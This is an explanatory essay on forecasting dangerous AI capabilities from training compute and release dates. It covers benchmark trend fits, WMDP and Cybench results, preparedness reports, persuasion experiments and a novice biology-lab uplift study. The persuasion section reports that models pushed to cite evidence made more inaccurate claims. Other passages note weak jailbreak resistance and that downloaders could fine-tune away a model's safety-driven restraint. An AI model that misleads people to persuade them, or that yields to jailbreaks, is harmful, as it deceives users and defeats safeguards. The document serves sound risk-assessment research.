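Among the Llama models, those trained with more compute score higher. But the trend of 12 points per tenfold increase in compute fails when comparing GPT-4 with DeepSeek-V2. GPT-4 used about 21 times as much compute, so it should score 16 points higher, but it scores 9 points lower. That 25-point discrepancy is equivalent to about a hundredfold difference in compute. This pair is an extreme case, and DeepSeek-V2 benefited from almost another year of progress in training methods. Still, anyone using the trend to estimate the compute needed for a given score could be wrong by a large factor.

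Some of the scatter arises because developers train small models on far more text than is Chinchilla-optimal. David Owen corrected for this in his 2024 paper *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* by using "scaled" compute, the smallest amount that could have reached the same loss according to the Chinchilla formula. For example, Llama 3 8B used 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, but an optimally proportioned model could reach the same loss with about 1.3 × 10^23 under the refitted version of the formula. The correction does not account for differences in data and training methods. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) reports that Owen could predict models' aggregate scores on BIG-Bench but not their scores on individual tasks, a pattern that controlled training runs had already shown.

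Another 2024 method, *Sloth*, by Felipe Maia Polo and colleagues, keeps compute as an input to the forecast and estimates how efficiently each model family converts it into a few underlying skills. Pimpale and colleagues explain that it can predict a large model's scores on many benchmarks if smaller models from the same family have already been tested on them. This is closer to what a developer planning a large run needs than predicting one test score from another, but the developer must first train and test some smaller models with the new recipe.

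### Forecasting from the release date

Pimpale and colleagues, who worked with the MATS programme and the safety organisation Apollo Research, wanted to forecast the best score that any model would reach by a given date. Developers rarely disclose the training compute of leading models any more, but release dates are public. The researchers therefore compared scaled compute with release date as a starting point, and tried three routes from each:

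- directly to the test score, with a sigmoid
- through the first principal component of other test scores
- through Elo, a rating that the website Chatbot Arena calculates from users' choices between two models' answers

Both indirect routes first fit a straight line from the starting point to the rating or component, using only models that set a new record. They then fit a sigmoid from that rating or component to the test score, using all models.

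They tested these six methods on 38 public models and six benchmarks. After sorting the models by date into four groups, they fitted each method on the earliest group and predicted the next, then added that group to the fit and repeated the process. The typical errors for record-setting models, in percentage points, were:

| Route to the test score | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
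|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through the first component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Release date did better than compute on both indirect routes, probably because it reflects both growing budgets and improving methods. Compute was more informative than release date about individual models. Predicting the scores of all models from one variable gave a typical error of 6.8 points with the first component, 8.0 with Elo, 10.2 with compute and 14.6 with release date. These comparisons are noisy because few models set records and some test periods lasted only two months.

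For their actual forecasts, the researchers predicted Elo ratings from release dates, then benchmark scores from Elo, because almost every leading public model has an Elo rating. One target was Cybench, a set of hacking challenges meant to resemble real security work. They ran 17 models with a simple program that gave each one a command line, Python and a file editor. They called this setup "low elicitation", where elicitation means the effort spent on prompts and tools to improve a model's performance. A "high elicitation" forecast also used the best published results.

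Improving the program that runs a model can matter as much as using a new model. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33 per cent with a simple program and 62.2 per cent with the best public one. Training compute and release date were the same in both cases, so neither could explain the difference.

In early 2025, Pimpale and colleagues forecast that Cybench scores in January 2026 would be 55 per cent with low elicitation and 66 per cent with high elicitation. They expected high-elicitation agents to reach 90 per cent around December 2026, with a 95 per cent range from April 2026 to April 2029. Checking the January forecast requires a Cybench score from a model of that date with comparable tools, but results on other hacking puzzles give a rough idea of the pace. OpenAI's models gained 49 points on the company's capture-the-flag exercise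 in three months of 2025, a rise that would take more than a year on the Cybench forecast curve. The puzzles and models differ, so this doesn't show that the Cybench forecast was wrong, but it suggests that hacking scores could rise faster than the researchers assumed.

They had warned that their forecasts might be too conservative, because they fitted them almost entirely to models that predate the spread of reasoning training. Later figures from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) support this. The index puts models on a single scale, as Ruan and colleagues' first component does. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the underlying statistical model, which estimates each model's capability and two properties of each benchmark, identified by Epoch AI as its difficulty and how steeply its scores rise with ability. The index currently covers 59 benchmarks and 264 models, according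 to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*.

Epoch AI finds that the highest ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. A forecaster who extrapolated at the slower rate would have been 8 points too low after a year. When it launched the index, Epoch AI estimated that 5 points roughly corresponded to a doubling of the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete about half the time. By that conversion, the forecast would have been about one and a half doublings too low.

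Unlike the component method, a forecast from dates has the advantage that nobody has to test the new model first. But it assumes that budgets will keep growing and methods will keep improving at their current pace. Because it leaves compute out, a regulator could not use it to set a compute threshold.

### The best score for a given amount of compute

Average scores can mislead a safety forecaster, because the same pretrained model can have very different abilities depending on what people do with it afterwards. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, therefore estimated how high scores can go after post-training for a given amount of pretraining compute. For each test, they looked for the score that 98 per cent of post-trained models at that compute level fall below. They preferred this "capability boundary" to the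 highest observed score because outliers were common. The boundary is a sigmoid:

q(C) = y0 + L × σ(a + b × log10 C)

C is the pretraining compute of the base model, y0 is the lowest level of the boundary, L is the difference between its lowest and highest levels, and a and b set the position and steepness of the rise. The fit constrains b to be zero or greater, so the boundary can't fall as compute grows.

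The data came from about 5,000 models with existing results and about 2,400 that the researchers tested themselves. They sorted the models on a public leaderboard into four periods, ending in March 2025, and used the boundary from each period to predict the next. A perfectly calibrated boundary would have 98 per cent of the new models below it at every level of compute. With a sigmoid boundary, the actual share differed from 98 per cent by an average of 2.2 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a flat boundary that ignored compute and 2.4 for a more flexible curve.

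Compute therefore helped, but in some compute ranges clearly more than the intended 2 per cent of new models beat the boundary. The average error of 2.2 per cent implies this, because an error in the cautious direction can't exceed 2 points even if every model falls below the boundary. The models that beat it are the ones a safety forecaster most wants to anticipate. Zhang and colleagues checked the boundary only at compute levels present in both periods, so their result doesn't show whether it would hold for a model larger than any before it.

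On four of the six tests, covering hard reasoning tasks, science, general knowledge and multi-step stories, the share of new models below the boundary stayed within 2 points of the target. The main exception was the hardest level of MATH, where new models kept beating the old boundary. There was a smaller early shift on a test of following instructions. In a later check of models released up to March 2026, the old boundary still mostly held except in mathematics, where the gains were concentrated among models with the most compute. Reasoning training is one likely cause of those gains.

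In a separate fit by parameter count, the estimated boundary on MATH for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3 per cent at the start of the data to 94 per cent at the end. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, it rose from 15 to 52 per cent. The MMLU-Pro boundary can rise for a given model size while staying stable for a given amount of compute, because developers can train a model of the same size on more text, which takes more compute.

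Pretrained models were already close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro but far below it on MATH and instruction following. This suggests that pretraining compute predicts what a model knows more reliably than it predicts skills that later training can improve. If the same holds for dangerous abilities, a forecast of hazardous biological knowledge would stay valid longer than a forecast of hacking skill. This is only a reasonable guess, because none of the six tests measures hazardous biological knowledge or hacking skill.

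When Zhang and colleagues repeated the principal component analysis, three components explained about 95 per cent of the variation in their data, but only the first clearly rose with pretraining compute. A dangerous ability that rises with general ability should therefore be easier to forecast from compute than one that depends on specialised training.

### Overlapping tests, leaked questions and missing data

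Scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together when the sample runs from very weak to very strong models. Height and vocabulary are correlated among children aged 5 to 15 for a similar reason, but among ten-year-olds, height barely predicts vocabulary. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.90 between individual benchmarks and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and noted that the values depend on the range of models tested. The correlations are also high partly because the index includes each of those benchmarks. The lowest correlation was 0.46, so general capability accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in scores on that benchmark.

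Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model can be much better in its own field than one would expect from its general score. A general score is therefore a risky substitute for a test of the dangerous skill itself. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into a separate index to judge the cyber abilities of Claude Mythos Preview.

If questions from the standard tests have leaked into a model's training data, a forecast based on its inflated scores will be too high. If questions from the target task have leaked as well, the forecast can look accurate because the score it predicts is also inflated. Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't account for leakage.

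Zhang and colleagues tested for benchmark contamination by checking whether models released after AIME 2025, a mathematics competition held that February, did better on it than their scores on older problems would predict. Across 90 models they did slightly better, but the difference could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.15). Epoch AI cites some evidence that developers of freely downloadable models tune them to benchmarks more aggressively than other developers do. Observational studies rely heavily on these models because their compute is easier to estimate.

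Compute estimates are often unavailable for the strongest models, so Denain had to leave out OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, and many other top performers. Available estimates may be rough. Epoch AI's 90 per cent range for GPT-4 runs from 8.2 × 10^24 to 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP, a factor of more than five. At 12 points per tenfold increase in compute, that range corresponds to about 9 points on GPQA Diamond. The estimates also generally exclude compute used after pretraining.

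The component method has a more basic limitation as a warning system, because it needs the new model's own benchmark scores. The developer only has those after training the model, when it could test for the dangerous skill directly. The method is most useful when that test is slow or expensive. Ruan and colleagues found that 12 carefully chosen models gave nearly the same curves as all 47. A testing institute could run a costly hacking exercise on a dozen models, fit a curve that predicts the results from ordinary benchmark scores, and use it to decide which new models to test in full.

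To make a forecast before training, a developer would have to start from compute and use the line for its own model family, with that family's θ and ν. For a new recipe, those values are unknown until several models exist, so the developer would first have to train a series of small models.

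## Dangerous knowledge and cyber skill set against compute

Most tests in the comparisons so far cover school subjects, general reasoning and programming. A chart of training compute against scores on a test of dangerous knowledge or skill would be more useful for safety. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) came close to making one in *Safetywashing*, while studying whether tests presented as measures of AI safety really measure general ability. If they do, a developer could train a bigger model and advertise its higher score as progress on safety.

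The study ran 26 chat models on dozens of safety tests. One was WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, which has questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The experiments on filtering training data used its biology questions. The study measured general capability by the first principal component of the models' scores on 12 ordinary tests, including MMLU, HellaSwag and GSM8K. This component captured 71 per cent of the variation between the models. For 21 of the 26 models, the study also took training compute from published estimates or, where there were none, calculated it as 6ND.

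To compare these quantities they used Spearman's rank correlation, which looks only at the order of the models. If there are n models and no ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here d is the gap between a model's rank on one measure and its rank on the other. Identical orders give 1 and opposite orders give −1. The results were:

| WMDP subject | Correlation with general capability | Correlation with training compute |
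|---|---|---|
| Biology | −0.875 | −0.911 |
| Chemistry | −0.811 | −0.830 |
| Cybersecurity | −0.860 | −0.857 |

The minus signs appear because Ren and colleagues scored every test so that a higher number meant a safer model. On WMDP, the safer model is the one that knows less, so they inverted the accuracy scores. The correlations with accuracy itself are positive, meaning that models with more training compute tended to get more of the hazardous questions right.

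These correlations are strong. In biology, a correlation of 0.911 across 21 models means that a typical model's rank by score was about two and a half places from its rank by compute. In chemistry, the typical gap was about three and a half places. Biology scores followed general capability slightly more closely than MMLU scores did (0.875 against 0.832), although MMLU was one of the 12 tests used to define general capability. In this sample, then, WMDP behaved much like another general knowledge test, and models that knew more in general also tended to know more hazardous material.

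However, a rank correlation does not show how much compute a given score requires, which a legislator would need to know to set a compute threshold. Suppose models trained with 10^22, 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP score 30, 35 and 80 per cent on one test and 30, 75 and 80 per cent on another. Both tests have a perfect rank correlation with compute, but scores pass 60 per cent above 10^23 FLOP on the first test and below it on the second.

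The choice of models also made a high correlation likely. They ranged from 0.5 to 180 billion parameters, and almost any measure of knowledge will rise with compute across that range. Eight of the 26 belonged to one series, Alibaba's Qwen1.5, so the models are not independent pieces of evidence. None of them were reasoning models. A correlation across ordinary models also does not rule out exceptions, since O'Brien and colleagues lowered WMDP-Bio scores by filtering the training text while keeping compute the same.

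Ren and colleagues also tested whether models resisted jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. For three kinds of jailbreak, the correlation between resistance and compute ranged from −0.09 to −0.23. With so few models, correlations this weak can't be distinguished from no relationship. So although training compute was a good guide to what these models knew, it was a poor guide to whether they could be made to reveal it.

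### What a knowledge score leaves out

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) tests dangerous knowledge indirectly, because publishing questions about how to make a weapon would help attackers. Its questions instead cover things a person would need to learn first, closely related topics, and individual components of an attack. The first version had 4,157 four-option questions and cost over $200,000 to develop. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question, and the team removed sensitive material.

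Li and colleagues say that a low score is more informative than a high one. A model that scores low probably lacks the knowledge to help with an attack, but a high-scoring model may still be unable to combine what it knows into the sequence of steps needed to make a weapon.

OpenAI's High threshold for biology depends on how much a model adds to earlier tools. Li and colleagues say that the areas covered by their questions on building a pathogen consist mostly of knowledge that a low-skilled person could readily find online, so a model could answer all the questions correctly and still add little to a search engine.

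Because the test is multiple-choice, models can also get some questions right from the answer options alone. Strong models now score so close to the maximum that the test does little to distinguish them.

### Four models in several different orders

Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives results for the same models on WMDP and on more demanding tests. Meta wanted to know whether releasing its Code World Model (CWM), a 32-billion-parameter programming model, would add to the risk from models that anyone can already download. It compared CWM with three of them: its own Llama 4 Maverick, Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b.

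| Model | WMDP-Bio | WMDP-Chem | WMDP-Cyber | Virology test | Cybench challenges solved (of 40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.4% | 76.5% | 70.5% | 27.3% | 7 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 83.2% | 65.9% | 69.0% | 25.7% | 10 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 86.3% | 73.3% | 61.4% | 40.7% | 11 |
| CWM | 78.1% | 64.6% | 63.6% | 23.8% | 10 |

The virology test is the text-only part of the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix problems in laboratory experiments. Human experts score about 22 per cent on it. Cybench is the set of hacking challenges on which Pimpale and colleagues tried to forecast performance. Here a model had ten attempts at each challenge and passed if at least one succeeded.

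Placing these models on a compute axis with the 6ND rule would require both the active parameter count of each model and the number of tokens it trained on. Qwen3-Coder uses 35 billion parameters per token and Llama 4 Maverick uses 17 billion, but Maverick would match Qwen3-Coder's compute if it had trained on about twice as many tokens.

But ranking these models by training compute can't match their scores on every test. Llama 4 Maverick scored nine points higher than gpt-oss-120b on WMDP-Cyber but 13 points lower on virology, so a ranking by compute is wrong on one of those tests whichever model used more. The same happens within WMDP, where Qwen3-Coder was about eight points ahead of gpt-oss-120b in cybersecurity and seven behind in chemistry, roughly as one would expect of a model built for programming.

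This is consistent with the high correlations in *Safetywashing*, since compute easily separates a very small model from a very large one. Meta picked these comparison models because they were popular and capable. Among models of similar strength, the choice of data and later training can easily outweigh a difference in compute. This makes forecasting harder, because decisions about thresholds usually concern models like these, near the top of the range.

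Knowledge scores in the table can also be a poor guide to performance on harder tasks. Llama 4 Maverick and gpt-oss-120b were nearly tied on WMDP-Bio, yet gpt-oss-120b did much better at virology troubleshooting. The virology scores have margins of error of about eight points, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain. In cyber, the model with the highest WMDP score solved the fewest Cybench challenges, and the one with the lowest score solved the most. That gap of four challenges could partly be luck, so I put less weight on this reversal than on the virology result.

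Meta also tested the models on ten practice machines from Hack The Box, a training site for security testers. It told the models what kinds of weakness each machine had, and when a model failed a step, Meta supplied the answer and let it continue. The models completed between 41 and 54 per cent of the steps on average, but none fully compromised a machine. All four had answered more than 60 per cent of the multiple-choice questions in WMDP-Cyber correctly. Answering such questions falls far short of automatically taking over a well-protected corporate network from start to finish, which is one of the outcomes Meta is trying to rule out.

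Low scores on these exercises can also understate what a model can do. On some Cybench challenges, gpt-oss-120b described a general strategy without carrying it out, possibly because of its safety training. Meta did not try to fine-tune this behaviour out of the models, though anyone who downloads one could.

### Cyber knowledge and cyber skill

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) covers more models. It reports results for 18 of them on four tests of security knowledge and on Cybench, and runs some with their step-by-step thinking both on and off. The models had one run at each Cybench challenge, with up to three submissions and 30 messages. These are some of the results, with SecEval, a set of over 2,000 multiple-choice questions, standing for the knowledge tests:

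| Model | SecEval | Cybench challenges solved (of 40) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.5% | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 70.1% | 1 |
| Qwen-3-32b, thinking off | 73.6% | 2 |
| Qwen-3-32b, thinking on | 74.7% | 7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 74.2% | 4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73.0% | 10 |

The two Llama models come closest to a controlled comparison of compute. The larger one used roughly 50 times as much training compute and scored 30 points higher on SecEval, but solved only one more hacking challenge. Qwen-3-32b solved five more challenges with thinking turned on, although its parameters and training compute were the same and its SecEval score barely changed.

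DeepSeek-V3 gives another reason to doubt that training compute predicts how models rank in cyber skill. It solved four challenges while Llama 3.1 405B solved one, yet it almost certainly used far less compute. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters on each token, so it would have needed about 170 trillion training tokens to match the compute of Llama 3.1 405B, which trained on 15.6 trillion.

Shanghai AI Lab concludes that reasoning makes models better at these challenges and so raises the risk of cyberattacks. The pairs in the table support this, and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, had the highest Cybench score. But it solved only one more challenge than the next three models, which solved nine each, and a difference of one challenge in a single run means very little. One of those three was Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet with its thinking switched off. Models without reasoning also had the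 best scores on two knowledge tests. Claude 4 Sonnet without thinking led on SecEval, and GPT-4o led on OpsEval, a test about running computer systems.

The Shanghai researchers also claim that models pose a risk on such challenges only once their general capability passes a critical level. They plot Cybench results against a capability score that runs from 0 to 1, and models below 0.4 solved almost nothing. All-or-nothing scoring probably explains some of that flat stretch, as with completed attacks on AISI's 32-step network. Meta's Hack The Box results show the same effect, with no machines compromised but about half the steps completed. Half of the capability score comes from the four security knowledge tests, so the chart doesn't cleanly compare hacking with general ability. It also doesn't show compute.

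### A newer model with a known compute figure

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) provides what a 6ND estimate needs. Beam is an open model with 501 billion parameters, of which it uses 23.4 billion on each token, and Reflection AI pretrained it on 23.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (2.34 × 10^10) × (2.38 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is less than a tenth of the compute for Llama 3.1 405B, and it leaves out everything after pretraining. Pretraining took about 22 days on 6,144 chips. The main reinforcement learning run took four weeks on about 10,500, or roughly twice as much chip time. Chips can spend much of a reinforcement learning run waiting or generating text, so twice the chip time may not mean twice the operations, but a figure for pretraining alone still misses a large part of Beam's training.

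Beam's rank among the 13 open models in the report depends heavily on the test. It came first on practical questions about dangerous human pathogens, with 61 per cent, and tied for third on virology, with 52 per cent. It was eighth in general molecular biology and eleventh at designing DNA fragments that a laboratory could join together. On WMDP-Chem it scored 62.4 per cent, nearly 16 points behind the leader. Beam's training compute is the same for every test, so it can't explain why Beam leads on one biological test and comes near the bottom on another.

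These scores can't simply be added to the table of four models above. For WMDP-Chem, Reflection AI compared the probabilities that a model gave to the letters A to D, without letting it reason first, whereas Meta let models write up to 65,536 tokens. The virology test is a newer version with a slightly different set of questions. Such a change of method could shift a score by several points, which would look like an effect of training on a chart against compute.

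### Models near a threshold

A forecaster needs models with known compute on both sides of a capability threshold to locate it on a compute axis. Beam's developer, Reflection AI, judged it to be on the lower side, rating its effect as limited in all four areas assessed, including biological weapons and cyberattacks. Meta likewise put CWM in its moderate category.

A model's failure to reach a capability threshold doesn't show that its amount of training compute is safe. Llama 3.1 405B solved only one Cybench challenge, but that doesn't mean 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP is too little for serious hacking. DeepSeek-R1 solved ten, and it is built on a kind of network that needs much less compute.

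At the upper end, compute figures are hard to get. Shanghai AI Lab's list of models gives parameter counts for every open model but for none of the closed ones, which produced three of the four best Cybench results. OpenAI's capture-the-flag scores and its August 2026 announcement about possible Critical cyber capability also lack compute figures. Outsiders can therefore plot such results and decisions by date but not by compute.

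Outside estimates would be of limited help. If compute grows fourfold a year, Epoch AI's range for GPT-4 spans about 14 months of growth. The range would probably be wider for models with long reinforcement learning runs, because outsiders would have to guess the size of those runs too.

Meta and Reflection AI both asked whether their model added much to the risk from models already available. Beam's virology score was more than twice that of human experts, but several other open models scored about as well, and Reflection AI judged that Beam added no material biological risk. If Beam had been the first open model to reach that score, Reflection AI might have decided differently. A threshold based on added risk moves whenever somebody releases a stronger model, so it doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of compute.

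## Trials with people: persuasion and laboratory work

Tests such as WMDP and Cybench check a model's answers against known solutions. Political persuasion has no answer key, so researchers have to show the model's arguments to people and measure their opinions. This is slower and more expensive, but it removes much of the guesswork in inferring a real effect from a test score. Among dangerous capabilities, persuasion also has the most direct experimental test of how scale affects it.

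### Short written messages

In *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion* (2024), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 24 language models write 720 short messages on ten American policy issues. They randomly assigned 25,982 adults to read a message by a model, one by a human researcher, or none, then asked how much they agreed with the policy. They measured the persuasive effect as the difference in average agreement, in percentage points, between people who read a message and those who read none. They fine-tuned all the open base models on the same instruction data so that differences in later training would not obscure the effect of size.

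A model of average size moved opinion by 5.77 points, and the effect grew with the number of parameters N:

effect = constant + 1.26 × ln N

A model with ten times the parameters is about 2.9 points more persuasive (1.26 × ln 10). Hackenburg and colleagues describe this as "sharply diminishing returns", because each extra point requires a model about 2.2 times as large. They also found that Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, the strongest models in the experiment, were not significantly more persuasive than Qwen1.5-7B, which has 7 billion parameters.

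That comparison makes the curve look flatter than it is. The researchers assumed that the two closed models had 300 billion parameters. At that size, the fitted line puts them about 4.7 points above a 7-billion-parameter model, a large gap when the average effect is under 6 points. The lack of a clear difference between these particular models partly reflects how far a single model can depart from the line.

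The researchers expected returns to run out soon because of a second analysis, which scored the messages on whether they were coherent, stayed on topic and argued for the assigned side. Once the researchers adjusted for this score, model size no longer had a significant effect. The two strongest models already had perfect scores, so larger models could not score higher. The researchers estimated a ceiling of about 12 points. But they had not planned this analysis in advance, and it covered only short messages from models with no special training in persuasion.

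### Conversations and the effect of compute

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) next tested conversations instead of written messages. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK, each of whom discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models instructed to persuade them. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. GPT-4o was 41 per cent more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message, and GPT-4.5 was 52 per cent more persuasive. A ceiling on the persuasiveness of written messages was therefore a poor predictor of how persuasive the same technology could be in conversation.

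The researchers compared 17 models before any special training in persuasion to measure the effect of scale. Training compute ranged from 7.2 × 10^21 FLOP for the smallest Qwen1.5 model to about 4.6 × 10^26 for xAI's Grok 3, a span of more than four orders of magnitude. The paper calls this "effective compute", but the figures are plain FLOP estimates with no adjustment for better methods. The figures for open models follow the 6ND rule, while those for closed models are outside estimates, some of them rough. For example, the GPT-4.5 figure is Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 multiplied by ten, based on what industry insiders said.

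The researchers estimated each model's persuasive effect and fitted a straight line against the logarithm of compute. A more flexible curve did not predict significantly better. The slopes were:

| Models in the fit | Points gained per tenfold compute | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All models | +1.59 | 1.07 to 2.13 |
| Open models with identical post-training | +1.83 | 1.42 to 2.25 |
| Models post-trained by their developers | +0.32 | −1.18 to 1.85 |

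The open models give the cleanest evidence, because the researchers trained all of them on the same 100,000 example conversations. But they came from only two series, Qwen1.5 and Llama 3, and the largest were Llama models, so some of the slope could reflect differences in pretraining text.

The result for models post-trained by their developers is easy to overread. Its interval includes zero, but it also includes 1.59, the slope for all models together. There were few such models, they covered a narrower range of compute, and each developer had trained them in its own way. The result doesn't show that compute stops mattering at the frontier. But anyone who used compute alone to rank the leading models by persuasiveness would have done badly:

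| Model | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Persuasive effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | 3.8 × 10^25 | 8.62 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | 3.8 × 10^25 | 11.76 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2.1 × 10^26 | 10.51 |
| Grok 3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 9.05 |

Grok 3 used an estimated 12 times as much compute as GPT-4o, so the line for all models predicts that it would be 1.7 points more persuasive, but it was 2.7 points less persuasive than the March version of GPT-4o.

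### How much post-training is worth

The two versions of GPT-4o presumably had the same scale and differed only in OpenAI's post-training, though OpenAI has not published the details. In a head-to-head comparison, the newer version was 3.50 points more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues set this against what their line predicts for models larger than any they tested:

predicted gain = 1.59 × log10(increase in compute)

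Training with ten times the compute of the current frontier would add 1.59 points, and 100 times would add 3.19 (the published figure, calculated from the unrounded slope). If compute grows fourfold a year, a hundredfold increase takes a little over three years. OpenAI apparently achieved a larger gain in under eight months without a larger model.

However, given the interval for the slope, 100 times the compute would add between 2.1 and 4.3 points. The slope for models with identical post-training gives 3.66 points, slightly more than the gain from OpenAI's post-training changes. It is safer to conclude that those changes had roughly the same effect as 100 times the compute.

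The uncertainty is much greater for a compute threshold. Gaining 3.5 points from compute alone takes about 160 times as much compute by the central estimate, with an interval from 44 to about 1,900 times.

Hackenburg and colleagues also trained models specifically to persuade. They used 56,283 conversations to build a reward model, which predicts how much each reply will change the listener's mind. At every turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 candidate replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August version of GPT-4o, which was trained with about 50 times as much compute. Fine-tuning on successful conversations did not significantly increase persuasion.

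According to the paper, this suggests that people with few resources could build highly persuasive systems. But the reward model was a fine-tuned version of GPT-4o, so the complete system had many more than 8 billion parameters. The method also helped less with models that their developers had already post-trained, adding 0.63 points on average.

A simple instruction could affect persuasiveness nearly as much as the reward model. Models told to argue with facts and evidence had an average effect of 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for models told only to be persuasive. The number of checkable claims a model made accounted for 44 per cent of the explainable variation between conditions. Many of the extra claims were wrong. With the fact-based instruction, 62 per cent of the March GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions.

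This instruction does not work for every model. When Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested it with American participants in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, it reduced GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 to 12.7 points. These points measure the share of people who support a policy, so they aren't comparable with those above. The paper's two experiments covered seven models and 19,145 people. On immigration, the chatbots raised support by 20.3 points on average, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video.

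Chen and colleagues attribute the newer models' persuasiveness to recent gains in general capability, because an older model had done no better than campaign adverts in an earlier experiment. This is plausible, but they did not vary capability while holding post-training constant. Anthropic's models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok 4 was the least, a difference that could just as easily be due to each developer's training methods as to scale.

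### Models against expert persuaders

In 2024, no model was significantly more persuasive than the human researchers' messages. In *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared models with much stronger persuaders, 56 elite debaters including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of preparation and could win up to £1,000. Participants exchanged text messages with either a debater or a model, without being told which.

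The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the models moved it by 13.9. The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters a coaching tool that showed what the model would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Their effect rose to 9.7 points, but the increase was not statistically significant.

The models lost their advantage over the coached debaters when the researchers held them to roughly the debaters' length and pace. The models normally wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. Under the limits, the difference in persuasive effect was 0.0 points (with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6), and the models' checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Across all the conditions, human and AI, the number of claims correlated closely with the persuasive effect.

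These results make the earlier curve harder to use for forecasting. The limits on length and speed reduced the models' persuasive effect by 4.2 points. On the 2025 slope for all models, a drop that large would correspond to about 440 times less training compute, but the training compute had not changed. The conversion is rough because the two projects used different issues and models. Still, it suggests a curve of persuasion against compute holds only for a particular format, and that a developer could substantially change a model's persuasive effect by changing how much it writes.

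The new experiments can't extend that curve either, because they did not relate persuasion to compute. They used six models from four developers. Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, reports in his newsletter *Import AI 462* that the strongest persuaders were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6. Without compute figures, outsiders can't tell whether larger training runs or better post-training put them ahead. The 13.9-point effect exceeds the 12-point ceiling estimated in 2024, but that ceiling was for written messages and may still hold for them.

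If the volume of claims drives persuasion, how much people are willing to read may limit further gains from scale. The researchers could not distinguish between several explanations for why more claims help. Each claim might add a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that a particular reader finds convincing. If the second explanation is right, a better model could become more persuasive without writing more, by choosing that argument sooner.

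Even experiments that measure opinion directly differ from ordinary life. Participants were paid, and the conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. Few voters would choose to argue with a chatbot for that long. The effects also faded. Among people whom the researchers surveyed again five to ten months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and that of human persuaders from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to detect.

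In another experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 raised donations by 21.3 per cent of the bonus, compared with 6.6 per cent for professional canvassers. When the researchers offered a new bonus about four and a half months later, they could not detect either effect. Lasting influence on an election would probably depend on how many people a campaign could reach and how often those people talked to the model, neither of which can be predicted from the model's training compute.

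### Novices in a laboratory

For biological weapons, the gap between a test score and a real effect is wider, because somebody has to carry out the laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested how much models help with such work. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet.

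Participants worked alone, without protocols or technical guidance, on tasks that mimic how a scientist would build a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a common laboratory virus. Four people with access to AI models (5.2 per cent) completed all three, compared with five people without access (6.6 per cent).

The models seemed to help with parts of the work. In the group with models, 68.8 per cent of people succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 per cent in the other group, and those with models succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance. The group with models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 procedural steps tracked. After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers pooled the results from all the tasks. They estimated that access to models multiplies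 the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 (about a quarter fewer successes) to 2.62.

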